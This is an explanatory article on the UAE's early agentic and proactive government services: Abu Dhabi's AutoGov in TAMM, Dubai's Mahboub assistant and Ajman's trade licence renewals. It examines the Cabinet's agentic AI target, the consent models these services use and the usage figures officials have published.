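# Early autonomous government services in the UAE: AutoGov, Mahboub and Ajman's licence renewals

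## The October 2026 report and the target it cites

Residents of the United Arab Emirates (UAE) have been able to renew licences and pay fines online for years, but they have had to find the right form, fill it in and follow it through themselves. Since late 2025, several governments in the country have announced AI software that does some of this work for them. On 30 October 2026, the state news agency WAM covered three of these services in one report, *UAE harnesses AI to deliver proactive, autonomous government services* (2026), which the news site Emirates 24|7 carried.

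The first is AutoGov, a feature of Abu Dhabi's government app TAMM that handles tasks such as renewals and utility bills. The others are Mahboub, the virtual assistant of Dubai's Roads and Transport Authority (RTA), and a service that renews trade licences in Ajman, the smallest emirate. WAM presented them as signs that AI "is shifting from answering questions to performing tasks", and linked them to a Cabinet aim to make half of government services agentic within two years. Agentic AI here means software built on AI models that plans and carries out the steps of a task.

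WAM describes the services in the present tense, though they were at quite different stages. The Abu Dhabi Department of Government Enablement (2025), which runs TAMM, had unveiled AutoGov a year earlier, on 14 October 2025. The National (2026) reported on Ajman's renewals in July 2026. The RTA had only just developed the new version of Mahboub and was still preparing to open it to the public when Emarat Al Youm (2026) described it on 22 October, eight days before WAM's report.

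### The Cabinet decision

The target that WAM cited dates from a Cabinet meeting on 23 April 2026. At the meeting, Sheikh Mohammed bin Rashid Al Maktoum, the UAE's prime minister and the ruler of Dubai, announced a framework to move "50% of UAE Government sectors and services" to agentic AI within two years, "for autonomous execution and decision-making". The quotations are from the official account of the meeting, Dubai Media Office's *Mohammed bin Rashid unveils framework to deploy agentic AI*.

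Two years from that date is 23 April 2028. The UAE Government's national portal page, *Agentic AI for Government Services*, gives the looser deadline "by 2028", which could strictly mean before that year begins. The two-year deadline is the better guide because the prime minister gave it himself, and Dubai Media Office's *Mohammed bin Rashid reviews progress of project to deploy Agentic AI* repeated it in May. About a quarter of the two years had passed by the time of WAM's report. In November the UAE also unveiled mira, an AI assistant for government services. Saseendran's (2026) *UAE launches mira, AI assistant for government services; available from March 2027* reports that people will be able to use it roughly a year before the deadline.

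It is less clear what the 50% is a share of. Within one announcement, the Dubai Media Office applied it to government sectors, then to sectors and services, and then to "government sectors, services, and operations". WAM's summary mentions only services. These definitions could produce very different totals. If a ministry has an AI system check its suppliers' invoices, for example, it has changed an operation but not a service that residents use.

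The meaning of "decision-making" is also unclear. Sheikh Mohammed spoke of models that can run "an independent series of actions without human intervention", but in the same statement he described AI as a partner "to support decisions", which is different from taking them. The wording on the UAE Government portal is slightly more cautious. It describes an assistant that can "complete permitted actions" and systems that carry out "authorised tasks", although it too includes making decisions among the things AI will do. The Cabinet announcement does not specify which decisions software may take alone, or who gives permission.

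Over the two years, the government will assess ministers, directors general and whole entities on how well and how quickly they adopt the change. Mohammad Al Gergawi, the minister of cabinet affairs, chairs the taskforce in charge, and Sheikh Mansour bin Zayed, a deputy prime minister, oversees the work. The government's stated aims are lower costs, higher productivity and faster services. Officials who are assessed on adoption have a reason to call a service agentic when it only partly fits the description, so the details of each service matter more than its label.

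### Which government runs which service

The UAE is a federation of seven emirates, each with its own government. The constitution assigns certain subjects to the federation, including foreign affairs, defence, nationality and residence, and leaves the rest to the emirates. The federal government therefore handles passports, residence visas and the national identity card. A shop normally gets its trade licence from the emirate it is in, and in Dubai the emirate's RTA licenses drivers and vehicles.

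All three services in WAM's report belong to emirate governments, while the Cabinet's plan provides for a phased rollout "across ministries and federal entities", with the aim of wider use "across the federal government". The Cabinet's wording doesn't clearly support counting the three services toward the national target, though a reader could easily assume they count because WAM mentions them alongside it.

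The emirates also have their own programmes and budgets. Rashid (2026), in *Abu Dhabi Invests $3.5 Billion in AI-Powered Government to Automate Public Services*, reported for Fortune that Abu Dhabi is spending $3.5 billion on what it calls an "AI-native" government, one that anticipates residents' needs and handles routine tasks automatically. AutoGov is part of that effort. It did not come from the federal plan, since Abu Dhabi announced it six months before the Cabinet set its target.

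Someone who opens a shop in Ajman gets the trade licence from the emirate and the staff's residence visas from a federal authority, so software acting for the owner needs records from both. To help with this, the Cabinet approved a data-sharing policy at its April meeting. The policy has government collect a piece of information once, and federal bodies, local bodies and the private sector can then use it under common rules. Without such sharing, people would often have to give an agent documents that another office already holds.

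The agent also has to identify whose records to fetch, and the governments share the national digital identity, UAE PASS, for this. A resident sets it up once on a phone and uses it to log in to federal and emirate services, prove their identity and sign documents with legal effect. Each authority therefore doesn't have to run its own accounts and identity checks.

A login, though, establishes only that the user is the licence holder, not that the holder has read this year's fee and agreed to pay it. A signature on a particular document comes much closer to establishing that.

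### Three ways to renew a licence

Al-Ittihad (2026), an Abu Dhabi daily, ran an Arabic article on the day of WAM's report, with a headline about services that anticipate needs and complete transactions, though a government can keep either promise without the other.

Suppose a woman runs a small print shop. Her trade licence expires on 1 March, and she can renew it only if her shop's lease is still valid.

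With a chatbot, she has to remember the date herself. She types a question in February, the chatbot replies with the fee, the documents she needs and a link to the form, and she does the rest. In *Agentic AI is coming to UAE government services*, an explainer for Gulf News, Varghese calls such systems reactive, meaning that they wait for a prompt, answer it and stop.

With an agentic assistant, the owner still has to remember the date, but she can write "renew my trade licence" and the software finds her record, checks the lease, fills in and submits the application, arranges the payment and reports back. Varghese describes much the same sequence for a residence visa, with eligibility checks at the start and a warning if a document is missing, and notes that the steps still happen but the user no longer sees them. This is convenient when the steps go well, but if the software picks up last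 year's lease by mistake, the owner misses the chance to notice, as she would have when attaching the file herself.

In the last case, she does nothing, and in January the government's system detects that the licence is about to expire and begins the renewal. This is a proactive service, which means the government starts it without waiting for an application. Axios' *UAE's big bet on AI* (2026) described AutoGov as a feature that handles paperwork and pays what a resident owes "without being asked".

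Licences suit automation because they fall due at known intervals, as do utility bills and routine health appointments, the other examples that the Abu Dhabi Department of Government Enablement gave at AutoGov's launch. The expiry date is already in a database, so the system has to guess very little about what the resident wants. A first application is harder because no register records that somebody is thinking of opening a business.

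An agentic system is supposed to work out for itself what steps a task requires. Much useful automation does not do this. A programmer could write a script that looks up every licence due in the next month, checks the lease register, charges the card on file and issues the new licence. The script would follow the same steps each time and stop at the first case its author had not foreseen. If an agentic system finds that the lease has lapsed, it should recognise that it has to deal with the lease first, do so, and then return to the licence.

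An agent and a fixed script can look identical to the shop owner, since the licence arrives either way. The order of steps is also weak evidence of which one is in use. The National reports that in Ajman, a customer whose lease has run out is guided through renewing it, and the licence renewal then continues automatically. Either an agent or a script with one extra rule could do that. The difference matters to the owner mainly in unusual cases, where a script tends to stop and an agent may carry on and get something wrong. It always matters for the Cabinet's target, because the target is for agentic AI and a fixed script doesn't qualify.

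### Who has to say yes

A licence renewal needs approval at several points. The word "autonomous" doesn't make clear who gives each approval, so it helps to distinguish three kinds.

Standing consent is permission, given once, for software to act each time a task falls due. The print shop owner switches on automatic renewal this year, and next January the system renews the licence. Outsiders can easily miss this consent. If a service pays a bill "without being asked", the resident may have agreed to this last year, or nobody may ever have sought the resident's agreement. Standing consent can also become outdated. By January the fee may have gone up, or the owner may have decided to close the shop, and the software will still renew the licence unless someone has built in a warning or a spending limit.

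Step approval means that the user confirms a particular step before the software continues. The system prepares the whole renewal, shows the amount and waits for her to press a button. This takes her a minute and gives her a chance to catch a mistake, but if she overlooks the message, the licence lapses as it would have before, even though she would have approved the renewal. The risk with standing consent is that the software acts when she would have said no. Which risk is worse depends on the task. Most people would rather have an unwanted reminder than an unwanted payment, but a lapsed licence can be expensive too.

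The owner can give or withhold both of these. An official's decision is one that a government employee must make before the transaction is complete, and the owner's consent cannot replace it. If she wants to add a new line of business to the licence, for instance, someone at the licensing authority may have to judge whether the premises are suitable. An authority can remove this stage by turning the judgement into a rule, such as "renew if the lease is valid and there are no unpaid fines". A person still made the decision, but made it earlier, for everyone at once, when writing the rule. Letting an AI model weigh each case is a bigger step, because nobody has settled the answer in advance.

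In the Cabinet's phrase "autonomous execution and decision-making", execution is largely work that residents used to do, such as finding forms and attaching documents, while decision-making, at least in a licensing office, is work that officials do. A service may automate much of the execution without changing how decisions are made. Varghese ends by asking where human intervention should remain. For a licence renewal, that means asking which of the officials' approvals the designers have kept.

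### Services without applications

Governments were providing services without applications well before agentic AI existed. Since May 2015, parents of a child born in Austria have generally not had to apply for the family allowance, a regular payment toward the cost of raising children. The registry office records the birth in a central register, and the data go to the tax authorities, which check whether the family qualifies and, if so, start the payments. If something is missing, such as a bank account number, the tax office writes to the parents to ask for it. This method needs a reliable register and clear rules, but it doesn't need an AI model to plan anything.

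Researchers call this idea a "no-stop shop". In *From one-stop shop to no-stop shop* (2019), Hendrik Scholta and three colleagues proposed going beyond the one-stop shop, the single office or website where a citizen can deal with many authorities. In a no-stop shop, the citizen receives a service without filling in a form or doing anything else. Their proposal concerns how government collects and shares data, and it does not depend on any particular kind of software.

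According to the April announcement, an earlier UAE federal programme, Government Services 2.0, introduced "proactive, data driven service delivery" and is one of the foundations for the agentic plan.

A service can therefore be proactive without being agentic, as the Austrian allowance is. An assistant that plans and completes the print shop's renewal, but only after the owner asks for it, would be agentic without being proactive. The Cabinet's framework conflates the two when it refers to systems that "perform tasks proactively and accurately". Agentic AI is most useful in cases the Austrian method cannot handle, where the records are incomplete or one renewal depends on another. Mistakes are also most likely in those cases, and the owner would probably want somebody to ask her first.

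## AutoGov in Abu Dhabi: renewals, bills and appointments

TAMM is Arabic for "consider it done". Before Abu Dhabi launched it in 2018, residents dealt with more than 30 government bodies, including the police and the health and transport authorities, each through its own channels. TAMM brought their services into one app and website, according to a case study by Apolitical, an online network for public servants. In 2023, Abu Dhabi merged TAMM with several other bodies to create the Department of Government Enablement, which has run it since, according to Business Wire's *Abu Dhabi Unveils World's First AI Public Servant at GITEX Global 2025* (2025).

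Bayoumi (2026) reported in the daily Emarat Al Youm that the TAMM app offered 1,199 services by August 2026, of which 1,125 were the emirate's own, 38 were federal and 36 were private. Five months before AutoGov's launch, The National (2025) had listed car registration, identity card renewals and utility bills among TAMM's popular features, so AutoGov automates things that many people already did in the app.

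TAMM has two AI features that are easy to confuse, the AI Assistant and AutoGov. The department put the AI Assistant, which users speak or type to, at the centre of the app in October 2024. At first it answered questions and made recommendations. Since the October 2025 update, TAMM 4.0, it can also complete many services for the user. AutoGov arrived in the same update and acts when a task falls due, without the user having to write to it. *Counterpoint Conversations* (2025), Counterpoint Research's summary of an interview with TAMM's director general, Mohamed Al Askar, also calls AutoGov an "AI Assistant".

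AutoGov's funding comes from Abu Dhabi's digital strategy for 2025 to 2027, the 13 billion dirham ($3.5 billion) programme behind the "AI-native" slogan. The strategy covers far more than TAMM. The Department of Government Enablement (2026) lists the full digitisation of government processes, more than 200 AI tools, a move to cloud servers that the UAE controls and a single system for managing government resources. The department projects that the strategy will add 24 billion dirhams to GDP and create 5,000 jobs, but it doesn't give AutoGov's share of the budget.

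Abu Dhabi also wants other governments to use its technology. In October 2026 it set up a company for this, TAMM Global (The National, *Abu Dhabi launches TAMM Global to export AI-powered government services worldwide*, 2026). The company will offer governments TAMM's technology and operating experience, according to the news site 24.ae (2026). Officials describing AutoGov are therefore also describing something close to an export product.

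### Which tasks it handles

At the launch, the department named three broad kinds of task: licence renewals, utility payments and routine health appointments. "Licence renewals" could mean a driving licence, a shop's trade licence or a permit for a water-sports craft, all of which exist in Abu Dhabi. None of the department's announcements about AutoGov lists the services a resident can automate today.

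Car registration is the best supported example, because two senior officials have cited it. Al Askar also mentioned the national identity card, according to Counterpoint Research. The card is a federal document, so AutoGov could renew it only with a federal authority's cooperation. The department's launch announcements don't mention the card. The clearest source for driving licences is a commercial guide, Dubizzle's *All About TAMM Drive and Transport Service Abu Dhabi*, which mentions them in a sentence about tasks that AutoGov can process "with prior consent". Dubizzle is a classified advertising site and gives no source for this.

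TAMM has a "Pay All" button for two telephone companies, a gas supplier and the emirate's two electricity and water distributors, according to Bayut's *A complete guide to TAMM Abu Dhabi Government Services*. The department hasn't said whether AutoGov can pay all of these bills or only some. Unlike a registration fee, which is roughly the same every year, a water bill can multiply because of a leaking pipe, and the customer would want to know about the leak before the bill was paid automatically.

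Health appointments are the least clearly described of the three services. The department hasn't said which appointments count as routine, or how the software picks a clinic and a time. Booking also leaves most of the task to the patient, who still has to attend. If the software chose an hour when she was at work, she would have to rebook the appointment herself.

It is hard to tell how much of this is running. Officials have described it in the present tense since the launch. In August 2026 Bayut said AutoGov could "automatically initiate" renewals and medical appointments, which is a weaker claim than saying it completes them. The fullest account from a user's side comes from Ruba Al Hassan, the department's director general of strategic affairs and future foresight, whom Rashid quoted in October 2026. "I enter my preferences, give my consent, and then I forget about it," she said of her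 car registration. She may have been describing her own experience, or only how the feature is supposed to work. Rashid presents it partly as something she wants the government to achieve.

### Renewing a car's registration

Renewing a car's registration involves more than paying a fee, so it is a good test of Al Hassan's description. Suppose a man in Abu Dhabi owns a five-year-old car whose registration expires on 1 June.

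To renew without AutoGov, the owner needs a roadworthy car, valid insurance and no unpaid fines, according to the UAE Government portal. Cars made in the previous three years are exempt from the inspection. Much of the checking has been automatic for some time. In Abu Dhabi Police's *Abu Dhabi Licensing Department E renewal of Vehicle Licenses* (2021), an official described an online system that verified the insurance and inspection certificate, checked that the owner had paid his fines, and offered to send the new licence by courier. In TAMM, the owner logs in with UAE PASS, opens the vehicle section and starts the renewal, which costs 120 to 1,000 dirhams depending on the vehicle, according to Khaleej Times.

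The AI Assistant has shortened vehicle renewals. Aisha Al Marzouqi, who leads TAMM's customer experience, told the Dubai newspaper Al Bayan (2026) in September that a renewal used to involve more than 12 services and procedures. Now the owner tells the system that he wants to renew, and it finds his car, shows the fines and lists insurers for him to choose from. The renewal happens at the owner's request, and he is present throughout.

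AutoGov is meant to provide services without people having to request them. The table compares the two, and "not explained" means that nothing in the department's announcements or officials' published remarks clarifies the point.

| Step | Renewal on request in TAMM | Renewal by AutoGov |
|---|---|---|
| Preferences | None needed | The owner sets them. Which ones exist is not explained |
| Consent | The owner asks each time | The owner gives it in advance. How long it lasts is not explained |
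| Start | When the owner opens the service | Before the registration expires. How many days before is not explained |
| Insurance | The owner picks an insurer | Not explained |
| Inspection | The owner takes an older car to a test centre | Not explained |
| Fines | The app shows them and the owner pays | Not explained |
| Fee | The owner pays, by card for example | Not explained |
| New registration | Arrives in the app or by courier | The renewal "just happens", in Al Hassan's words. How the owner hears of it is not explained |

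Officials have described the beginning and the end, but the middle is where most of the work is.

Insurance is probably the hardest part. To renew a registration, the owner needs a policy valid for 13 months, according to Dubizzle's *Guide on Car Registration and Renewal in Abu Dhabi*. This covers the new 12-month registration and a 30-day grace period. Last year's policy will have only about a month left, so someone has to buy a new one every year.

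TAMM can sell the car owner an insurance policy through a company called Shory. But if AutoGov bought the policy, it would be choosing a private contract for him, at a price that may well be higher than the registration fee. It would also need his choice between the legal minimum, which pays only for harm to other people, and a policy that covers his own car too. If AutoGov doesn't buy the policy, he has to buy it himself before the due date, so he still has to remember his registration.

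The inspection can't be fully automated, because someone has to drive the car to the test centre. TAMM already offers inspection appointments, so AutoGov could perhaps book one and remind the owner to go. If the car fails, the owner has to get it repaired and bring it back. Cars less than three years old don't need an inspection.

Dubizzle notes that drivers can dispute fines in TAMM as well as pay them. A system that automatically pays every fine to finish a renewal might pay one the owner meant to contest.

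AutoGov's task is easy when the car is new and the owner has already bought insurance and has no fines. It only has to check three records and charge a fee. This is a real but small convenience for the owner. In the interview with Counterpoint Research, Al Askar said he aimed to give people back the two minutes that a digital service might take. Preventing missed deadlines is probably more valuable, but a reminder would achieve most of that.

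### Dubai's automatic renewal of 2018

Dubai offered a similar service seven years earlier, in 2018, when the RTA let motorists subscribe to automatic registration renewal at no extra charge. Nothing in the published description involves an AI model.

The RTA's 2018 manual, *Auto Renewal Subscription*, covers many of the questions in the table. Owners select the vehicles to include, set a limit on what the system may spend on fines, and choose how many days before expiry it should start, up to 90. They must also set up an electronic wallet for the payments and confirm an email address for notifications. Owners can't subscribe if the car has no insurance or inspection, the registration has already expired, or they have no wallet.

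Gulf News' *Now, have your vehicle registered automatically* explained that older cars could also join, but the RTA would renew them only after they had passed their test. An owner with several cars could also renew one without paying the fines on the others.

This arrangement was less ambitious than AutoGov and openly left the insurance and the inspection to the owner. But the owner could see what he was agreeing to, including the most a renewal could cost him in fines. The manual explains how to subscribe but not how to unsubscribe.

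Abu Dhabi claims to have launched "the world's first AutoGov function". AutoGov is the product's own name, so the claim is hard to dispute but means little. If it refers to the first government service to renew a document automatically under a standing instruction, Dubai's service did this earlier. AutoGov may still be the first to cover renewals, bills and health appointments in one place, or the first to use AI for it, though Ajman makes a rival claim for its trade licences.

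### What the user controls

Al Hassan's account fits standing consent. Other descriptions sound more drastic but are compatible with it. In its January 2026 review, the Department of Government Enablement wrote that AutoGov handles recurring needs "without users having to ask". Apolitical explains more precisely that once a user has set preferences, the system can act without a fresh request. Al Hassan also told Rashid that using AutoGov is optional. These accounts suggest that residents have to switch it on, and that the government won't start charging people who never agreed. But "optional" could also describe a feature that is on until someone turns it off, so it would help if the department stated the default.

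It isn't clear whether users can choose to approve each step instead. At the launch, the Abu Dhabi Department of Government Enablement said that users could "customise automation". Lacsina (2025), in *Abu Dhabi unveils world's first AI-powered public servant at GITEX Global 2025*, wrote of "automation levels" for different services. Neither the department nor Lacsina says what the levels are. A natural set would range from a reminder, through a prepared renewal that waits for approval, to a renewal that goes ahead without approval. That would be sensible, because someone could let AutoGov renew a registration and still approve each water bill.

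The announcements contain nothing about a limit on payments, or about what happens if a fee rises or a card expires. If a car owner's card expires in May, his car could be unregistered in June, and he would be less likely to notice than before because he no longer thinks about the renewal.

There is slightly more information about notice before a payment. TAMM's dashboards remind people of coming deadlines, and Dubizzle says AutoGov sends renewal reminders. It is useful to be reminded that a registration expires soon, but nobody has described a message telling the owner that the system will take, for example, 400 dirhams on Thursday unless they object.

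The announcements don't explain how to cancel either, though an optional feature can presumably be turned off. Suppose the man sells his car in April. TAMM should have a record of the sale, particularly since November 2026, when Abu Dhabi announced a used-car market in the app that draws on government vehicle records (Emirates 24|7, *Abu Dhabi launches TAMM Marketplace to buy, sell used cars*, 2026). A well-built system would end the standing consent when the ownership changed. If he only planned to scrap the car, he would have to stop the renewal himself.

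The app may show some of these settings when a user switches AutoGov on. Residents would still benefit from being able to read them before deciding whether to trust AutoGov, as Dubai's motorists could.

Officials have said more about security. In August 2026 Al Askar told Al Bayan that TAMM had not gone down since its launch, and that specialist hacking teams brought in to test it had failed to break in. This is reassuring about outsiders who might misuse a stored payment method, but it has little bearing on the likelier problem, that the system works normally and pays for something the car owner didn't want.

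### Whether an official reviews the case

An official may have little to review in a car registration, since a fixed rule can determine whether the insurance, inspection and fines are in order.

TAMM as a whole seems to work largely like this. According to Bayoumi, the department said in August 2026 that about 77% of the year's transactions had finished instantly, with customers receiving the result when they submitted the request. Officials can't have weighed those cases individually. But many were probably payments, which never required judgement, so the figure doesn't show that software has replaced officials' judgement in 77% of decisions.

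The Department of Government Enablement (2025) went further two weeks before AutoGov's launch, when it said that TAMM 4.0 would include "predictive decision processing for routine approvals and compliance checks". Since officials give approvals, this appears to be about the government's side of a transaction. The word "predictive" is odd here, because checking whether a fine is unpaid involves no prediction. It would fit a model that estimates whether an application is likely to be in order, but such a model will sometimes be wrong about an applicant who met every condition. The department didn't say which approvals it meant, whether they include AutoGov's renewals, or whether an employee looks at the refusals.

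The same announcement mentions preserving "human oversight and accountability" in a passage about training government staff in AI. It doesn't identify who checks an AutoGov renewal or whom a resident can contact when a renewal fails.

### How much people use it

In its January 2026 review of the previous year, the department reported that TAMM had 3.8 million users and more than 1,150 services, and had completed more than 1.9 million service cases through conversational AI. At a briefing on 14 August 2026, it reported 55.5 million transactions since the start of the year and 4.6 million registered users. Bayoumi also gives a satisfaction rate of 94%, up from 92.5% in January, and annual savings of 722.8 million dirhams.

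None of these figures measures how many people use AutoGov. A registered user is anyone with an account, including people who used it once to pay a parking fine. In its January review, the department put Abu Dhabi's population at just over 4.1 million, which is fewer than the app's current number of registered users. Visitors can register too, and some accounts are presumably dormant.

The transaction total has a similar problem because it combines services that people carried out themselves with any that AutoGov carried out for them. It averages about 7.4 million a month, but AutoGov's share can't be worked out from it.

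The 1.9 million cases probably measure use of conversational AI rather than AutoGov, which is meant to spare people from having to talk to software. AutoGov was also less than three months old when the department published the number.

That number is also hard to reconcile with the same review's claim that TAMM "resolves 95 per cent of requests through AI". At the 2026 rate of transactions, 1.9 million cases would be about a week's business. The 95% must therefore refer to a narrower set of requests, such as questions to the assistant, or use a much broader meaning of "through AI". The department doesn't define "requests" or "through AI".

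Its estimate of how many visits to service centres were avoided is no better as a measure of AutoGov. When AutoGov had only just launched, Al Askar told Ghaith (2025), of the newspaper Aletihad, that the figure was 34 million a year, so AutoGov can't have contributed to it. The estimate had passed 36 million by January and reached 45 million by August. AutoGov may account for some of that growth, but the number of users grew over the same period, and ordinary online services save visits too.

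To judge AutoGov, one would want to know how many residents have switched it on, how many renewals it has completed without help, and how many it abandoned or had to reverse. The department gave none of these figures in its launch announcements or in the January review, although it celebrated AutoGov by name in the review. The omission was understandable in January, since few registrations would have come due in under three months. By October 2026, AutoGov had been available for a full year and anyone who switched it on at launch should have had an annual renewal fall due, so the department ought to have the figures.

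### "AI public servant" and "self-learning"

On the second day of the launch, the Department of Government Enablement (2025) called AutoGov "the world's first AI public servant" and a "self-learning system".

A public servant usually holds an office, applies the government's rules to other people and answers for the result. AutoGov's documented work consists mostly of tasks that a resident, or perhaps an assistant he employs, would otherwise do, such as submitting the renewal and paying the fee. Al Askar's longer phrase, "transactional AI public servant", is a bit more accurate because it limits the job to transactions. The difference matters to the car owner because his own assistant would query a fee that looked wrong, whereas AutoGov belongs to the government that charges the fee, and nobody has said whether it would query anything.

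The department didn't explain what AutoGov's "self-learning" covers. In the same announcement, Al Askar said the new TAMM uses AI to adapt to users' profiles and preferences, so AutoGov might learn, for example, that someone prefers morning appointments. That would be useful and fairly harmless. Learning how much a person is willing to pay, or which fines they tend not to dispute, would be much more sensitive, and a resident who had consented to a car renewal wouldn't necessarily have consented to that.

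The tasks need very little machine learning. Dubai's 2018 service used only a spending limit and a number of days. AI would help more with the less straightforward parts of a renewal, such as comparing insurance policies or finding a test appointment that suits the owner, but the department has not explained these parts. Counterpoint Research calls AutoGov agentic, and it may be, but the steps officials have described so far could run on a fixed script.

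## Mahboub in Dubai: vehicle services in one conversation

Customers write to Mahboub, the RTA's assistant, in Arabic or English on the authority's website, in its app or on WhatsApp. Unlike AutoGov, it acts only after a customer sends a message. With the upgrade that the RTA announced on 22 October 2026, a driver should be able to ask for a renewal in one message and have the software settle the car's fines and then renew the registration, without leaving the chat.

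The original version of Mahboub could already renew licences in 2018, so WAM's contrast between answering questions and performing tasks understates what it could do and makes it harder to see what is new.

### From website chatbot to generative AI

The RTA introduced Mahboub at GITEX, Dubai's annual technology fair, in October 2018. In the RTA's *The sophisticated ‘Mahboub’ AI initiative at GITEX 2018* (2018), Mohammed Al Khayat, the agency's director of smart services, described about 90 services. Some gave information, such as which documents a driver needs to renew a licence. Others looked up a customer's records, such as the balance on a nol card, which passengers use to pay for public transport. Al Khayat said customers could also complete transactions, such as renewing driving licences and vehicle registrations. This version worked only on the website and used natural language processing,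 which in chatbots of that period usually meant matching a typed sentence to one of a list of known requests.

The RTA then added Mahboub to its app and, in July 2019, to WhatsApp. This made it available to more people without necessarily expanding what it could do. The WhatsApp version began with 64 information services, according to Zawya's *RTA launches automated chat on WhatsApp channel* (2019). One was "the renewal of vehicle registration", which presumably meant that drivers could learn how to renew there but had to renew elsewhere.

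Use of Mahboub grew quickly when the pandemic began. It handled 135,128 chats in March and April 2020, up from 45,754 in the previous two months, and transactions rose by 610%, according to the RTA's *Mahboub reports 610% upsurge in transactions, 195% hike in chats during Covid-19* (2020). The number of transactions per chat therefore rose to about 2.4 times its earlier level. The RTA attributed the increase to the lockdown. It didn't publish the number of transactions, so the total may still have been small.

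In January 2024 the RTA let people book driving tests through Mahboub on WhatsApp. It was still working on adding a digital identity check, according to Dubai Media Office's *RTA launches driving test appointment service*.

In the same year, the RTA moved Mahboub fully to generative AI, which composes replies instead of picking ones that staff wrote in advance. Dubai Media Office's *AED 4.4 billion in Digital Revenues for RTA in 2024* reports that the use of generative AI in Mahboub rose from 30% to 100% in both languages, but doesn't explain what the percentages measure. It lists two benefits, better answers and a single login for Mahboub and the RTA's apps. The login helps with transactions, since an assistant can't fetch a driver's fines without identifying the driver, but neither change adds a new transaction.

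By August 2025 Mahboub offered fine payment and vehicle renewal, and drivers could prove their identity with UAE PASS and pay through Dubai's Sadad platform, according to the RTA's *Revamping Services and Initiatives Through the Virtual Assistant (mahboub)* (2025). Every step in the fines-and-renewal example therefore existed more than a year before the agentic upgrade, which adds the ability to join the steps together. In September 2025 the RTA also added Madinati, a service for reporting damage in the city by sending a photo on WhatsApp.

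The RTA's own counts are a poor guide to this progress, because it has counted different things at different times.

| Date | Services | What the RTA counted |
|---|---|---|
| October 2018 | About 90 | Information, look-ups and transactions |
| June 2020 | 145 | Information, look-ups and transactions |
| January 2024 | Over 250 | Information and procedures, on WhatsApp |
| August 2025 | 330 | "Diverse services" |
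| End of 2025 | 32 | Interactive services |
| November 2026 | 5, plus about 100 | Vehicle services that customers can complete in full, plus information services |

The RTA had only 105 digital services across all its channels in 2025, according to Dubai Media Office's *AED 5.3 billion in Revenue Generated Through RTA’s Digital Channels in 2025*, so most of Mahboub's 330 services must have been answers to questions. The 32 interactive services are probably a better measure of what a customer could do before the upgrade. The fall to five isn't necessarily a cut, since Emarat Al Youm reported that the new abilities add to what Mahboub already offers.

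### Three transactions per hundred conversations

The RTA reported in the August 2025 release that Mahboub had handled over 27 million conversations and completed 800,000 transactions. That is about one transaction for every 34 conversations. The totals appear to count from the launch in 2018, but the wording could also mean from the introduction of the generative AI version in 2024.

The ratio suggests that people have mostly used Mahboub to ask questions. It doesn't show how often Mahboub fails, because somebody who asks when the metro closes and gets the right answer doesn't need a transaction. The share of people who began a renewal in the chat but didn't finish it would be a better measure of failure. The average also hides any change over time. If most of the transactions came in the last year or two, the recent rate could be well above three per hundred. The RTA doesn't define a transaction,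 so the total may combine registration renewals with nol card top-ups.

Mahboub was popular for asking questions, but it handled only a small share of the RTA's transactions. If the count of 800,000 transactions began in 2018, Mahboub averaged roughly 10,000 a month. According to Dubai Media Office, the RTA's self-service kiosks handled more than 1 million transactions in 2025 alone, and its website handled 11 million.

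Use of Mahboub may have grown since. The same 2025 results mention a 20.6% rise in transactions in the passage about Mahboub. But revenue from all of the RTA's digital channels combined also grew by 20.6%, so the figure may not be specific to Mahboub.

The RTA also reported that Mahboub passed 1.5% of chats to staff, which it took as a sign of "high accuracy". If the rate held for all 27 million conversations, staff took over about 400,000 of them, half the number of transactions. An accurate assistant would transfer few chats, but the rate could also be low because customers gave up, telephoned instead or couldn't find the button for reaching a person.

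The RTA says Mahboub cut demand on call centres by "up to 70%", which is some evidence that customers weren't simply phoning instead. But "up to" gives only the highest value, the RTA didn't publish a baseline, and its apps and website were taking over work from the call centres in the same years. None of these figures measures whether the answers were right, which someone would have to judge by checking a sample of conversations.

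### Fines first, then the registration

A driver in Dubai has two unpaid speeding fines on her car, and its registration expires in three weeks. She has already bought insurance, and the car has passed its inspection.

On the ordinary website, she would enter her details, select the car and choose the renewal service. She would also have to deal with the fines. She could have renewed up to 150 days before the expiry date, according to Dubai.ae's *Vehicle Registration*.

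In the upgraded Mahboub, she writes that she wants to renew her registration. According to Emarat Al Youm, the system then activates specialised assistants to arrange and carry out the necessary steps. The RTA hasn't published the design, but systems of this kind usually have one program that interprets the message and passes each part of the job to a more specialised program. Here, one might handle fines and another registrations. Specialised programs are easier to test, and a mistake in one is less likely to affect an unrelated service.

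She proves who she is with UAE PASS, presumably early on, because the software can't look up her car and fines until it has identified her.

The owner next pays the fines and then renews the registration, an order that follows from the RTA's rules. Under those rules, an owner renewing a registration pays only the fines on that car, according to Emirates 24|7's *RTA revises fines payment procedures*. A well-built assistant would apply the same limit and deal with a second car's fines only if the owner asked about them. The RTA hasn't said whether Mahboub does this.

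She pays through Sadad Dubai, the Dubai government's online payment platform. *Sadad* is Arabic for payment or settlement. In English, the RTA has written the name as "Dubai Sadad" and Gulf News as "Dubai Pay". Because the platform is shared, the RTA doesn't need a separate payment system for its chatbot.

Once the payment goes through, the software completes the renewal in the same conversation. The RTA says a vehicle transaction takes under five minutes. It had already promised licensing transactions "within minutes" in 2025, so users may save more time by not having to find and open the second transaction than through faster individual transactions.

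The published descriptions leave out the insurance and the inspection. If the driver had forgotten either, a useful assistant would tell her before taking any money. Otherwise she could pay the fines, see a receipt, assume the car was legal for another year and go on driving with an expired registration.

### What the software works out and what the driver confirms

The software has to work out from one short message which services the driver needs, which assistant should handle each and in what order. This is a limited form of planning. Emarat Al Youm named four vehicle services in the initial scope: renewing a registration, paying fines, issuing a clearance certificate and renewing the reservation of a number plate. A clearance certificate shows that the owner has nothing left to pay, so fines have to be paid before that step too. With so few services, a programmer could write down every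 sensible sequence in advance.

The language model probably helps most at the start, when it interprets the driver's request. A driver might write "my car papers run out this month" without using the word "registration". People in Dubai phrase requests in too many ways for a fixed menu to cover, and the RTA has adjusted its models to the local context, according to Emarat Al Youm. But planning how to carry out a request is a different ability from understanding it, and the RTA has published much less about planning. Its Arabic name for agentic AI translates literally as "assistant AI", which arguably describes Mahboub better than "agentic AI" does.

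As in Abu Dhabi, a fixed rule can determine whether the driver qualifies for a renewal, and nothing in the announcements suggests that the model is used to decide this.

The driver makes the request, passes the identity check and pays. The payment is a form of step approval if she has to authorise it each time, as payment platforms normally require, but the RTA hasn't said explicitly that she does. It also hasn't said whether she pays the fines and the renewal fee separately. If she does, she sees the fines on their own and can stop there if she disputes one. If they are combined into a single total, she could easily approve everything because she wants the renewal, though an itemised bill would largely solve this.

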